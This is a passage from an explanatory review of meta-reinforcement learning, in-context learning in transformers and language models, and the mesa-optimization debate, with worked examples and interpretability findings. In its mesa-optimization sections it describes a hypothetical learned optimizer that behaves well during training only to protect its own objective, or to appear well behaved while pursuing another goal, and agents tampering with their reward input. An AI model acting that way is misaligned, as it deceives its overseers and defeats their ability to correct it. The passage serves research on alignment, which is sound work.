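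The method needs the best actions to be supplied during training, though actions from an ordinary trained agent worked almost as well. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) went further and removed the rewards from the record. Their transformers saw only which of two actions or two attempts was preferred, yet performed about as well as reward-based versions on bandits, navigation and robot control.

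| | Meta-RL, as in AdA | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | the agent's own play | another algorithm's learning histories | any record of play, plus the best action |
| Outer loop favours | high reward over a lifetime | predicting the learner's next action | predicting the best action |
| Source of exploration | the later reward it brings | the algorithm being copied | uncertainty about the best action |

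Only meta-RL directly rewards an agent for giving up immediate reward to get information. The other two methods are easier to train because they provide a correct answer at every step.

### Language models on bandits

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without additional training. In the main task, a model chose among five buttons for 100 rounds. One button gave a reward with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.4. The prompt described the task and listed the results so far.

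The researchers looked for runs in which the model stopped choosing the best button altogether. A greedy player, which tries each button once and then always presses the one with the highest success rate so far, shows how this can happen. The best button fails on its first press 40% of the time, and at least one of the other four succeeds on its first press about 87% of the time. If both happen, the best button's success rate is 0, while another button's stays above 0 however often it later fails. The greedy player therefore never presses the best button again in at least about 35% of runs.

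GPT-4 with the basic prompt did worse. In a longer test of 500 rounds, it abandoned the best button in more than 60% of runs. Other combinations of model and prompt spread their choices almost evenly and never settled on a button.

The researchers varied the prompt in five ways, which gave 32 designs. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only with one prompt, which hinted that it should explore, let it reason step by step, and summarized how often each button had been pressed and its average reward. Over 200 rounds, GPT-4 with this prompt earned about as much reward as Thompson sampling. When the researchers replaced the summary with the raw list of results, GPT-4 no longer explored well.

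The summary is a sufficient statistic for this task, so GPT-4 could choose sensibly once it had the right numbers, but it did not reliably extract them from the history. Most of the language models that Sawyer and colleagues tested on Alchemy had a similar weakness. A trained RL² agent condenses the history in its hidden state. An external summary is much less useful in complex tasks, where a player may meet each situation only a few times, leaving little to average.

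These experiments were expensive, so most of the GPT-4 results come from only ten runs per prompt. The models tested are from 2023 and are now several generations old.

### Training a language model to explore

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion weights, to predict the total reward that would follow each action on three-armed bandits. The training included no bonus for exploring. After each round, a new bandit replaced the old one with a fixed probability. In the table, random play scores 0 and a player who knows the best arm scores 1. The ε-greedy algorithm usually pulls the arm with the best record but sometimes picks one at random.

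| Average rounds per bandit | ε-greedy | Thompson sampling | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 |

When the bandit changed after almost every round, learning about it was no use, and the model did no better than chance. It also failed when its context held only 32 tokens, but scored 0.55 with 64 tokens and 0.79 with 256. The model therefore needed both a task that persisted across rounds and a context long enough to span several rounds, as meta-RL theory predicts.

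Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to depend on a third condition, that training count rewards from later rounds. When they counted only the reward from the current round, the model still explored bandits about as well as before. They attribute this to noise in the model's estimates, which vary erratically with the details of its context while evidence is scarce. Its choices therefore vary too, and they settle down as evidence accumulates. The result resembles Thompson sampling, but the model is not giving up reward to get information. In a grid world where the agent had to find a goal and avoid holes, ignoring rewards from later rounds during training lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41. Exploration in a bandit is therefore weak evidence that an agent will give up reward for information.

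These results seem to conflict with Norman and Clune's, whose RL² agents learned to stay with a safe arm. The training data may explain the difference. Norman and Clune's agents collected their own data, whereas Rentschler and Roberts trained their model on records of random play, which kept including rewards from every arm. Rentschler and Roberts's bandits also had no safe arm, so exploring did not mean giving up a safe reward from the start.

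Other researchers have since trained language-model agents on text tasks that allow several attempts, as in the 2026 paper on cross-episode meta-RL. Researchers can therefore apply the 2016 outer loop to a network that has already learned from text.

### What could the layers be computing?

Theorists have asked which learning rules a transformer could carry out in a single pass through its layers. *Transformers as Decision Makers* provides a framework for the imitation methods. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats the Decision-Pretrained Transformer as a special case of a scheme in which one algorithm collects the data and an expert supplies the actions. Later work has concentrated on temporal-difference learning, a standard method for estimating how much reward will follow from each state. It uses the same kind of prediction error as the standard model of dopamine:

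*δ = r + γ v(next state) − v(current state)*

Here *v* is the current estimate for a state, *r* the reward and *γ* the discount factor. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, prove that a transformer with suitable weights performs one round of such updates in each layer:

*new v(s) = old v(s) + Σₖ K(sₖ, s) × δₖ*

The sum covers all the steps in the context, and *K(sₖ, s)* is the attention from state *s* to the state where step *k* began. Suppose the context shows a move from A to B and then a reward of 1 on leaving B, and each state attends only to itself. All estimates start at 0. The first layer raises the estimate for B to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second layer raises the estimate for A to 0.9. Each further layer carries the effect of the reward one step further back.

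Like similar theorems dating back to Cotter and Conwell, this one shows only that suitable weights exist. But the 2026 paper also proves that these weights minimize a particular training loss, which is a reason to expect that training could find them. Its proof that the estimates converge requires each state to attend almost entirely to itself, with more than 95% of the attention if the discount factor is 0.9. *One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of construction to several families of robot tasks with one set of weights. Both papers cover only how to evaluate a fixed policy, while a complete learner also has to improve its policy and decide what to explore.

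Some evidence suggests that language models compute similar quantities. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Demircan and others that found representations resembling temporal-difference errors inside language models as they solved reinforcement learning tasks. This makes the theory more plausible, but it does not show that the models implement a complete learning algorithm.

### Unfamiliar games in 2026

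ARC-AGI-3, a set of game environments that a player has to work out by playing, is a much harder test of learning by trial and error than a bandit. In March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve all the environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted that month.

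A model has to gather evidence through its own moves in such a test, so it cannot do well by following examples in a prompt. This makes the test closer to AdA's tasks than to GPT-3's. The scores are strong evidence that the best language models can now explore an unfamiliar environment and use what they find, so Krishnamurthy's results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The scores are less informative about how the models do it. A final score doesn't show how performance changed during a game, so it cannot separate what a model learned while playing from what it already knew about games in general. A model might also infer the rules from a few observations, without gradually reinforcing the moves that worked. The scores also don't show whether the ability came from predicting text, later training on reward, or both. GPT-6.2 Astra's gain of almost 30 points from a different setup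 shows that a score depends on the software around the model as well as on its weights.

Controls from the earlier work would help here. Wang and colleagues removed the reward from their agents' inputs, and the robot hand team erased the network's memory mid-run. Researchers could delete a language model's record of its earlier moves halfway through a game. If its play fell back to the level of its first moves and then recovered, the improvement must have depended on what it had learned in context.

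## Were these inner learning algorithms optimizers with goals of their own?

Training can give a network a learning algorithm that nobody wrote. AI safety researchers asked whether it could also give the network a goal different from the one the designers trained for. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) set out this worry in detail and named the 2016 meta-RL agents as the nearest existing example. A year later, researchers disagreed about whether those agents were evidence for this worry.

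### What makes a system an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as plans or actions, for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A route planner that compares possible routes by length is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well but isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works inside.

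By this definition, the outer loop is an optimizer, because it searches for weights that earn a high reward. Its criterion is the base objective, which for a meta-RL agent is the expected reward over a lifetime. If the resulting network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below"), and the criterion in its search is its mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever training happened to produce. Once training stops, the base objective no longer affects what the network does.

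The goal an agent learns can differ from the goal it was trained on without anyone noticing during training. Suppose an agent trains in mazes where it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. If researchers move the agent to mazes with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, it may go to the doors, go to the red objects, or wander around. If it wanders, it has lost its skill, but if it heads straight for the red objects, it has kept its skill and is using it for the wrong goal, which could be much more dangerous in a powerful system.

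Preventing this kind of mismatch is the "inner alignment" problem. In an extreme version, the mesa-optimizer understands the base objective and pursues it during training only to keep the outer loop from changing the mesa-optimizer's own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call their work speculative and write that machine learning systems in 2019 certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

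### Why varied tasks might favour search

They also offer a simple model of when training would produce an inner optimizer. Suppose the environment has *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. The outer loop has a limited amount *P* of "optimization power", measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. It can spend this power on tuning the network's behaviour for each situation separately. Or it can spend *f(x)* of it on building a network that does *x* bits of optimization itself, in whatever situation it faces. The total for each situation is

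*(P − f(x)) / N + x*

For example, suppose *P* is 1,000 bits and each bit of inner optimization takes 10 bits to build. With 5 situations, tuning alone gives each situation 200 bits, while using all of *P* on inner optimization gives each 100. With 100 situations, tuning gives each 10 bits, while inner optimization still gives each 100. The two are equal at 10 situations.

Meta-RL agents train on an almost unlimited number of tasks, so the model seems to predict that they will contain inner optimizers. But bandits don't fit its main assumption, because a single rule for using wins and losses can find the best arm in every bandit, even though that arm differs from one bandit to the next. The model also doesn't distinguish search from other useful computation at run time. A network can adapt to each new bandit by updating a few running averages, without comparing plans. The model therefore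 gives good reason to expect adaptation to move into the network's activations, but weaker reason to expect it to take the form of search.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss several other influences:

- A preference for simple networks favours search. A list of every turn in a long maze can take more space than a general method for finding a path, so training might produce a general maze solver even from a single maze.
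- A preference for fast networks works against search, because answers computed in advance are quicker to use.
- Memory favours search by letting a network spread a long calculation over several steps.
- Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and half of a search algorithm may be no use at all.

The last of these is an obstacle even for much simpler strategies, such as the exploration that Norman and Clune's agents with the safe arm failed to learn.

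### Where the 2016 agents fit

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization. A meta-optimizer's task is optimization, as when one system tunes the settings of another system's gradient descent. In mesa-optimization, the task can be anything, and the network ends up optimizing because doing so helps with that task.

Meta-RL fits neither description neatly. The outer loop rewards an agent only for collecting coins, which suggests mesa-optimization, but the researchers chose the tasks so that the agent would have to learn. Hubinger and colleagues therefore call this an attempt at meta-learning that uses mesa-optimization. They cite both 2016 papers and describe such work as "the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research".

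This statement reports the two groups' claim to have found a learning procedure inside their networks, but it doesn't say that the networks search. Elsewhere, Hubinger and colleagues write that it would be hard to tell whether any given network is a mesa-optimizer, because researchers could not interpret networks well enough and had no precise general definition of an optimizer. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's co-authors, later led the 2020 study that compared trained LSTMs with ideal Bayesian learners.

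### The dispute of August 2020

In August 2020, Adam Scholl raised the question on an online forum about AI safety. He had read the 2018 paper on the prefrontal cortex and an interview with one of its authors, Matthew Botvinick, who directed neuroscience research at DeepMind. In his episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Botvinick recalls that the effect seemed "almost magical" when his group began to understand it. He contrasts it with other forms of meta-learning, which somebody has to engineer. This form, he says, happens automatically, and "you can't stop it," if a system has memory, reinforcement learning shapes how it uses that memory, and the training tasks are related.

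Scholl read this as a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization, and as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it. If so, future systems might contain optimizers nobody intended, which alarmed him. He was also puzzled that, if human brains work this way too, people don't regularly suffer catastrophic conflicts between the two levels of optimization.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that basic theory already predicted the result. An agent that can't see which arm is better has to base its choices on past rewards, just as an agent playing Pong has to look at where the ball is. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, and here every good policy uses the history. Shah was willing to say that the network learns through its activations, but he objected to treating this as a new finding.

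He added that people used "likelihood of mesa-optimization" to mean two different things. One was the chance that a network's weights encode a search algorithm, for which the paper provided almost no evidence because it reported only how a good policy behaves. The other was the chance that a trained agent will learn without further weight changes, and he could not imagine an intelligent agent that didn't.

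Hubinger agreed with Shah that the work was not new evidence for mesa-optimization, since it gave no information about the networks' internal structure. He also thought RL² was a better example than the prefrontal paper. His agreement with Shah puzzled Scholl, because Hubinger had co-written the sentence that called such work the closest to producing mesa-optimizers. The two positions are compatible, because a system can be the best available candidate for a mesa-optimizer even if nobody has shown that it is one.

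One of Scholl's answers was that the researchers had been surprised, and most of them had published on machine learning before. Shah conceded that this counted against his claim that the result would be obvious to specialists. But he noted that Duan and colleagues had presented RL² as a method they had got to work, without calling the outcome surprising.

The agents' results support Shah more on theory than on practice. Theory predicts that the best bandit policy depends on the history, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy, and often it didn't. Only 14 of 50 networks mastered the simulated version of Harlow's task, and V-MPO failed to learn Alchemy's chemistry from reward alone. Successful runs were therefore informative about what the outer loop could achieve. The failures also count against Botvinick's remark that nobody can stop the effect.

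Scholl also argued that some of the behaviour looked like search. The 2016 tests with the two-step task had suggested planning, and he found it hard to see how an agent could quickly find its way out of a maze without searching. But Akam and colleagues had shown in 2015 that learned habits can produce the same choices in that task. The maze argument confuses two meanings of "search". An agent can explore corridors until it finds the target and then remember the way, without comparing possible routes in its memory.

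His last argument used the brain as an example. If the prefrontal theory is right, and the prefrontal cortex searches among plans, then one learning algorithm has already produced another that searches. The argument is reasonable but needs both premises. The evidence for the theory is mixed, and the simulations behind it cannot show that the prefrontal cortex searches among plans. Shah responded that if "search" is broad enough to cover any fast learning, then every generally intelligent agent is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment could make this more or less likely.

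### Would a simple heuristic do?

Another participant, Nevan Wichers, objected that the network might follow a very simple rule, such as usually picking the action that had brought the best rewards in the last ten steps, without having to consider or evaluate possible actions. Another commenter replied with evidence that the networks do more than this. Their activity seemed to track the sufficient statistics of the Bayes-optimal solution, whereas a simple rule like the one Wichers described would need only a single unit.

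Behaviour alone can settle part of this disagreement. If two arms pay a coin with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a player who stays after a win and switches after a loss will leave the better arm after 40% of pulls on it and the worse arm after 60%. In the long run, this player makes 60% of its pulls on the better arm and earns 0.52 coins per pull. A player who combines evidence from many pulls will approach 0.6. An agent that does much better than 0.52 on such bandits must therefore be using more than the last result.

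Mikulik and colleagues' comparison, published later that year, strengthened the reply for small tasks, but it shows only that the heuristic isn't crude. A network can keep excellent statistics without comparing plans. It can feed them into a simple decision rule, which is how the reply itself described the networks.

### Search and control

The dispute depended partly on whether optimization has to involve search. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) distinguishes selection, in which a system evaluates various candidates and picks one, from control, in which it acts on a single situation and keeps correcting its course. Demski illustrates the difference with two ways of finding a target. A heat-seeking missile uses control, because it keeps turning towards more heat. Someone with a device that can teleport to any point and back could use selection, trying various places before choosing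 one.

Demski was responding to Hubinger and colleagues, who count only selection as optimization. He doubted this was right and did not want to restrict the word to either selection or control. In the August 2020 discussion, he applied the distinction to meta-RL. The agents might contain no search and still be controllers, like a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is cold. A thermostat is harmless because it has one fixed response. Demski thought a controller that runs a reinforcement learning algorithm would be more worrying, because it could adapt to new situations and behave in unforeseen ways.

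But he was unsure whether the agents had a learning algorithm in this stronger sense. He described a series of models that predict the weather. The first learns that rain always lasts two days. A better one learns that long wet spells are more likely to continue. If the patterns keep changing, the model has to work out the current pattern from recent days, and by then it resembles a general-purpose learner. The models get better at using evidence through the series, but a new agent with its own goal never has to appear.

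Other participants described a similar scale, from locating a task to learning one. A bandit agent locates its task, because it already knows how to play bandits and only has to find out which one it has. An agent that learns a task gains abilities it didn't have before. This matters for safety if people rely on a system being unable to do something, since the system might later learn to do it without further training.

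Demski first called the agents significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common, but during the discussion he came to see them as only a small amount of evidence. He still came away more worried about inner alignment. He had thought that mesa-optimizers appeared rarely and suddenly, but he now saw a gradual scale from narrow adaptation to general learning and expected larger systems to keep moving along it. His concern is reasonable, but it comes from an argument about future systems and depends little on the 2016 experiments.

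### Does the network learn, and does it search?

Concluding that an adaptive network has its own goal requires evidence that it learns, that it searches, and that the objective of its search differs from the reward. Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the next.

In one example, a player gets only three pulls in a lifetime on a two-armed bandit, and every payout rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each arm. The following table lists which arm to pull in every case that can arise if the player follows the table from the start.

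| Wins and losses so far | Pull |
|---|---|
| None | A |
| A: 1 win | A |
| A: 1 loss | B |
| A: 2 wins | A |
| A: 1 win, 1 loss | B |
| A: 1 loss; B: 1 win | B |
| A: 1 loss; B: 1 loss | A |

The table is Bayes-optimal. A player who follows it earns about 1.67 coins on average, while one who ignores the results earns 1.5. The table also passes the first step, because the player's choices improve as the counts change even though the entries, like frozen weights, stay fixed. By Beck and colleagues' definition, the table is part of a reinforcement learning algorithm, since it turns past actions and rewards into a way of acting.

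It fails the second step. The player looks up one row and takes the action listed there. Nothing in the table represents a coin, an expected reward or an alternative action. All the searching happened earlier, when somebody worked out the entries, as with the bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues likewise write that a model that separately stores an output for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer.

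A program without a table could instead solve the problem again from scratch before each pull. It would follow the possible results of pulling each arm to the end of the lifetime, then pull the arm with the higher expected total. This program is an optimizer. If it breaks ties the same way as the table, it makes exactly the same choices, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching three-pull lifetimes, however many they watched.

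Changing the task could give indirect evidence. If a researcher adds a fourth pull, the table has no row for it, while the program can calculate what to do given the new length. But success on a new task isn't conclusive either, because a simple rule can also work beyond the cases it came from. The agents trained on easy bandits with related arms did well on harder ones, and keeping a running score would have been enough for that.

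For lifetimes of 100 pulls, a table of this kind would need about 4.4 million rows, one for each possible set of counts. Wang and colleagues' bandit network had 48 units and roughly 10,000 weights, so it must have used a much more compact rule. For example, it could have computed a score for each arm from that arm's counts and pulled the arm with the higher score.

Whether this formula counts as search depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The network scores two options and favours the better one. But an image classifier also scores every possible label and outputs the one with the highest score, and Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are not, in general, optimizers. Their definition must therefore require more than a final choice between scores. A natural requirement would be an internal process that generates options and evaluates their consequences, though they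 don't say exactly what qualifies.

Among the early experiments, the best candidate for an inner optimizer is the network in the 2018 planning task, which had five steps to work out a route for an arrangement of rewards it had never seen. Bandit tasks are a poor place to look for one, because a network can play a small bandit Bayes-optimally without planning if it has already learned the best choices during training.

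### Does its objective differ from the reward?

A network that doesn't search has no mesa-objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, but it can still behave as though it had a goal. They call the goal that best fits a system's behaviour its "behavioural objective", and they point out that even a bottle cap has one, namely to behave like a bottle cap. A behavioural objective is informative only if it predicts what the system will do in new situations.

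The known failures of the 2016 agents don't reveal a different goal. When agents trained on related arms stayed with the worse of two independent arms, a mistaken belief about the other arm was enough to explain the choice. An agent that cared only about reward would have made the same mistake. The red-door agent is different because it may know where the blue door is and still go to the red object.

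The 11-armed bandit would allow a better test. The agent learned to pull the last arm first because its payout revealed the target. Researchers could train an agent that is sometimes shown the target at the start, but only when the target is one of certain arms, and then show it a target among the other arms. If it still pulled the last arm first, it would have kept a behaviour that no longer helped. This could still be a fixed habit rather than a goal, so the researchers would also need to know whether the agent chose its actions by search.

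### What it means to read the reward

The red-door agent has no reward signal it can use after training, but a meta-RL agent receives its last reward as an input at every step, even with frozen weights. If red objects stop giving reward and blue doors start, a meta-RL agent that has learned to follow rewards can change its behaviour within a lifetime. This makes some mistakes easier to correct in meta-RL agents than in ordinary ones.

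This doesn't make reward the network's goal, because the reward is just another number in its input. Suppose researchers gave the network 1 minus the reward at each step, while the outer loop still maximized the true reward. The network would learn to return to arms that produce a 0 in its input. Training determines how the number affects the agent's behaviour, and the number can mean different things within the same task. On the 11-armed bandit, for example, a payout could be either the prize itself or a code for where to find it.

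For the same reason, a frozen agent responds to the number it receives, whether or not the number is accurate. When Wang and colleagues raised or lowered a network's prediction-error input in a 2018 simulation, its preferences shifted accordingly. In normal training, the number always matches the true reward, so an agent trying to earn reward would act the same way as one trying to make the input high. If an agent could tamper with its input, the two goals could require different actions, and its training would not have determined which goal it followed. None of the bandit agents could tamper with their input.

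Hubinger and colleagues consider systems that get information about the base objective from their input instead of storing all of it in their weights. They think training may favour such systems because the weights need to store less. One kind of system uses the information because its own objective is to do whatever the base objective requires. Another uses it to appear well behaved while pursuing a different objective. A network that responds to reward could in principle be either kind or, like the table, neither.

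Some learners better fit what Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, calls a steered optimizer, which keeps receiving guidance while it learns and acts. In Byrnes's picture of the brain, the neocortex learns a model of the world and makes plans, while older structures calculate rewards and send them to it throughout life. Evolution selected the whole arrangement but doesn't intervene as a person learns. An inner alignment problem remains, because the learner may come to want something other than what the rewards were meant to encourage. A person could in principle want "whatever my subcortex is trying to reward me for", and Byrnes suggests that hedonism may be the closest thing to this.

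A frozen meta-RL agent is only partly like a steered optimizer. Rewards guide its behaviour throughout a lifetime, but they can't change the rule it uses to respond to them, and its memory of them is erased at the next reset. In a brain, rewards can also change the synapses, and so change what the animal will want later. The frozen agent has nowhere to store a lasting goal acquired this way, because only its weights outlast a lifetime and rewards can't change them.

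### Was the learning spontaneous?

In the interview, Botvinick says that the second learning algorithm emerges "out of thin air". This is accurate in the sense that nobody wrote the algorithm or specified how the hidden state should represent the arms. But the researchers chose the tasks, inputs and scoring so that an agent would have to learn from its rewards to do well. Duan and colleagues set out to train a network that would learn, as Hochreiter and colleagues had in 2001.

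The distinction matters because Hubinger and colleagues worry about optimization that the programmers never intended. The 2016 agents are good evidence that training can produce an algorithm nobody wrote, but poor evidence that it can produce an ability nobody wanted, since the set-up was designed to reward learning.

Botvinick's conditions may still arise without a designer. In the same Lex Fridman Podcast episode, he observes that everyday life never repeats exactly, but that most of what people do resembles something they did before. An agent trained in a similarly varied world might also meet related tasks. Reinforcement learning isn't essential either, since Botvinick's second example, Santoro's network with external memory, learned from correct labels.

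In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes later argued that people would probably design the learning algorithm of a generally intelligent system themselves, as they have designed every well-known one so far, rather than leave its invention to training. He writes that automated search is best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles.

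He anticipates meta-learning as an objection and replies that, as far as he knows, it only adjusts some settings in a human-designed algorithm. This doesn't describe RL² well, because people wrote the outer algorithm but training produced the inner one. He allows that there may be exceptions, but says none he knows of had led to the field's best results. He also accepts that GPT-3 is in a sense a learning algorithm, and that an automated search produced it, but he doubts that this kind of learning would be enough for general intelligence.

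GPT-3 is the better example of learning that nobody planned, because OpenAI trained it on ordinary text not divided into tasks. Demski found it odd that people saw mesa-optimization in the bandit agents but rarely in GPT-3, even though both improve while their weights are frozen. He saw no reason to expect the inner learner to be more agent-like in one than in the other. The same three steps apply to both. A language model that picks up a pattern from its prompt has reached the first step, but we can't tell from its answers alone whether it has reached the second.

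## What has been found inside trained networks since 2020?

The dispute of August 2020 was hard to settle because nobody knew what the networks were computing. Researchers have since examined the internal workings of several small networks. Some contain a learning algorithm close to gradient descent, and an agent trained on a puzzle game contains plans and a process much like search. Other agents skilfully pursue the wrong goal, though the evidence comes only from their behaviour.

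### A step of gradient descent in one attention layer

A single attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). Suppose a network has to learn a rule of the form *y = wx* from two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and then predict *y* for *x* = 3. The right value of *w* is 2, so the answer is 6. Gradient descent starts from *w* = 0 and changes it by

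*Δw = −(η / N) × Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ*

where *η* is the learning rate and *N* the number of examples. With *η* = 0.3, the first step raises *w* to 0.15 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.5. The prediction for *x* = 3 is then 4.5.

An attention layer can reach 4.5 without computing *w*. It matches a query against keys, as in SNAIL, and adds up the examples' values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. Here the query is the new *x*, each key is an example's *x*, and each value is an example's *y*.

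| Example | Value | Key × query | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 6 |
| (2, 4) | 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 24 |

The contributions add up to 30, and multiplying by *η/N* = 0.15 gives 4.5. The two methods multiply the same numbers in a different order.

The layer also updates the examples by subtracting the current prediction from each answer, which leaves errors of 0.5 and 1. A second layer applies the same operation to these errors and adds 0.15 × (0.5 × 3 + 1 × 6) = 1.125 to the prediction. The total is 5.625, which is what a second step of gradient descent would give.

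This construction uses "linear" attention, which omits the softmax that an ordinary transformer uses to turn the matches into shares adding up to 1. It also shows only that suitable weights exist. More importantly, training produced such weights. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on random regression tasks, each with ten examples of ten inputs. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best learning rate. After a simple rescaling, averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones did not reduce accuracy. On inputs larger than those in training, the predictions of the layer and the gradient step worsened in the same way. The match between the weights is the strongest part of this evidence, because a different algorithm could have produced matching predictions.

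Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each layer so that later steps work better. The match was less close with ordinary softmax attention. Rabinowitz's experiments with LSTMs had ruled out plain gradient descent, but not variants like this.

### What "mesa-optimization" means in this work

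The 2022 paper describes the trained transformers as mesa-optimizers, meaning that they learn a model by gradient descent while they process their input. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) used the term to emphasize that training, not the network's design, produced the mechanism. The mechanism adjusts a small set of numbers, used to predict the rest of the sequence, to reduce the squared error on the input so far. It doesn't choose actions.

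It is debatable whether this fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires a search guided by an objective represented inside the system. In the example above, the network never compares candidate values of *w* or computes the squared error. But gradient descent in the outer loop doesn't compare candidates one by one either, and Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimizer. By the same standard, the inner version qualifies, even if a one-layer network takes only one step. Its objective is also very close to the base objective, because both penalize squared prediction errors. These networks are therefore good evidence of inner optimization, but they give no reason to suspect a different goal.

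The researchers had trained the 2022 networks on lists of worked examples. In 2023, they trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. In the simplest version, each observation was the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so the network could not store the matrix in its weights.

The first layer learned to join each observation to the one before it, which produces the pairs of inputs and answers that the later layers need. In a six-layer network with linear attention, the researchers replaced the 3,200 weights of each attention head with a formula containing 16 adjustable numbers, and the network predicted almost as well. The evidence is less direct for standard seven-layer transformers. Their error fell with longer inputs almost exactly as it would for seven steps of the proposed algorithm,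 and the next observation became easier to read from their activations with each layer.

The trained networks could also learn from a list of regression examples, a format that had not appeared in their training. Their learning was imperfect because the first layer paired every item with the one after it, so it also treated each answer as an input and the next example's input as its answer. The joins between examples had caused a similar problem in the artificial language GINC.

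### Do language models do this?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that people had drawn conclusions about language models from much weaker claims. A transformer may be able to imitate gradient descent, and may learn to do so on regression tasks, without a model trained on text doing anything similar. They give several reasons for doubt:

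- In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the hand-built construction would leave more than 99.99% of the key and query weights at zero. The real weights are nowhere near that sparse.
- The construction has the number of examples built into its weights, through *η/N*, although a user can put any number of examples in a prompt.
- A gradient step on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, since 6 + 24 equals 24 + 6. Language models are sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt.

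They also compared the two kinds of learning by giving LLaMA-7B up to eight examples of a text classification task in its prompt, and separately training its weights on the same examples. The two methods favoured different next tokens. The ten most probable tokens overlapped less between the methods than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Training the weights on eight examples gave 42% accuracy on a set of news articles, and reaching 69% took 512 examples.

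Some of these objections are weaker than others. Von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the weight matrices need to match their construction, and two matrices with few zeros can have a product that is mostly zeros. The direct comparison also tests a slightly different idea, because Shen and colleagues changed LLaMA's actual weights, whereas the hypothesis concerns a small model held in the activations. They also tried changing only the value weights of a single layer, where such a model might be, but they acknowledge that they could not search all the possibilities. The sensitivity to order is harder to dismiss. It rules out an exact batch gradient step, and LLaMA was also more sensitive to order than two common variants of gradient descent that process examples in sequence.

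The 2023 paper on next-token prediction, which appeared shortly before this criticism, partly answers it because its networks did not train on lists of examples. But they trained on number sequences from a family the researchers had designed, which is still far from text. Another objection is that much of the theory leaves out the softmax. The 2026 proof by Xie and colleagues includes it, but only for estimating the value of a fixed policy.

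*Context Collapse* (2026) still lists gradient descent and Bayesian inference as separate accounts of in-context learning, but they need not conflict. On the 2023 tasks, the transformers approached the best linear model, which is also the most probable one under the correct Bayesian prior. Gradient descent describes how the layers reach the answer given by Bayesian inference.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

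Sokoban is a better place to look for search than regression, which doesn't require planning. The player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used ordinary model-free reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on 900,000 small levels with four boxes each. The network's hidden state has the same layout as the board. The best version passes its state through three LSTM layers three times before each move, and it solved 99% of new levels.

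The network's behaviour suggested planning. Making it wait a few steps before its first move raised its success rate on harder levels by about 5%. The board didn't change during the wait, so the gain must have come from further computation. The network's performance also fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes. But a good set of learned rules might generalize well too, and these tests could not show what the extra computation was doing.

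Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the agent's plans in its hidden state. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the hidden state at each square whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. A second probe predicted the agent's own route. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions for each square formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and became more accurate when the agent had time to wait.

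A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then altered the hidden state to represent the short route as one the agent would never take and the long route as the one to start on. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after changes to each of the three layers. As a control, the researchers made changes of similar size in random directions.

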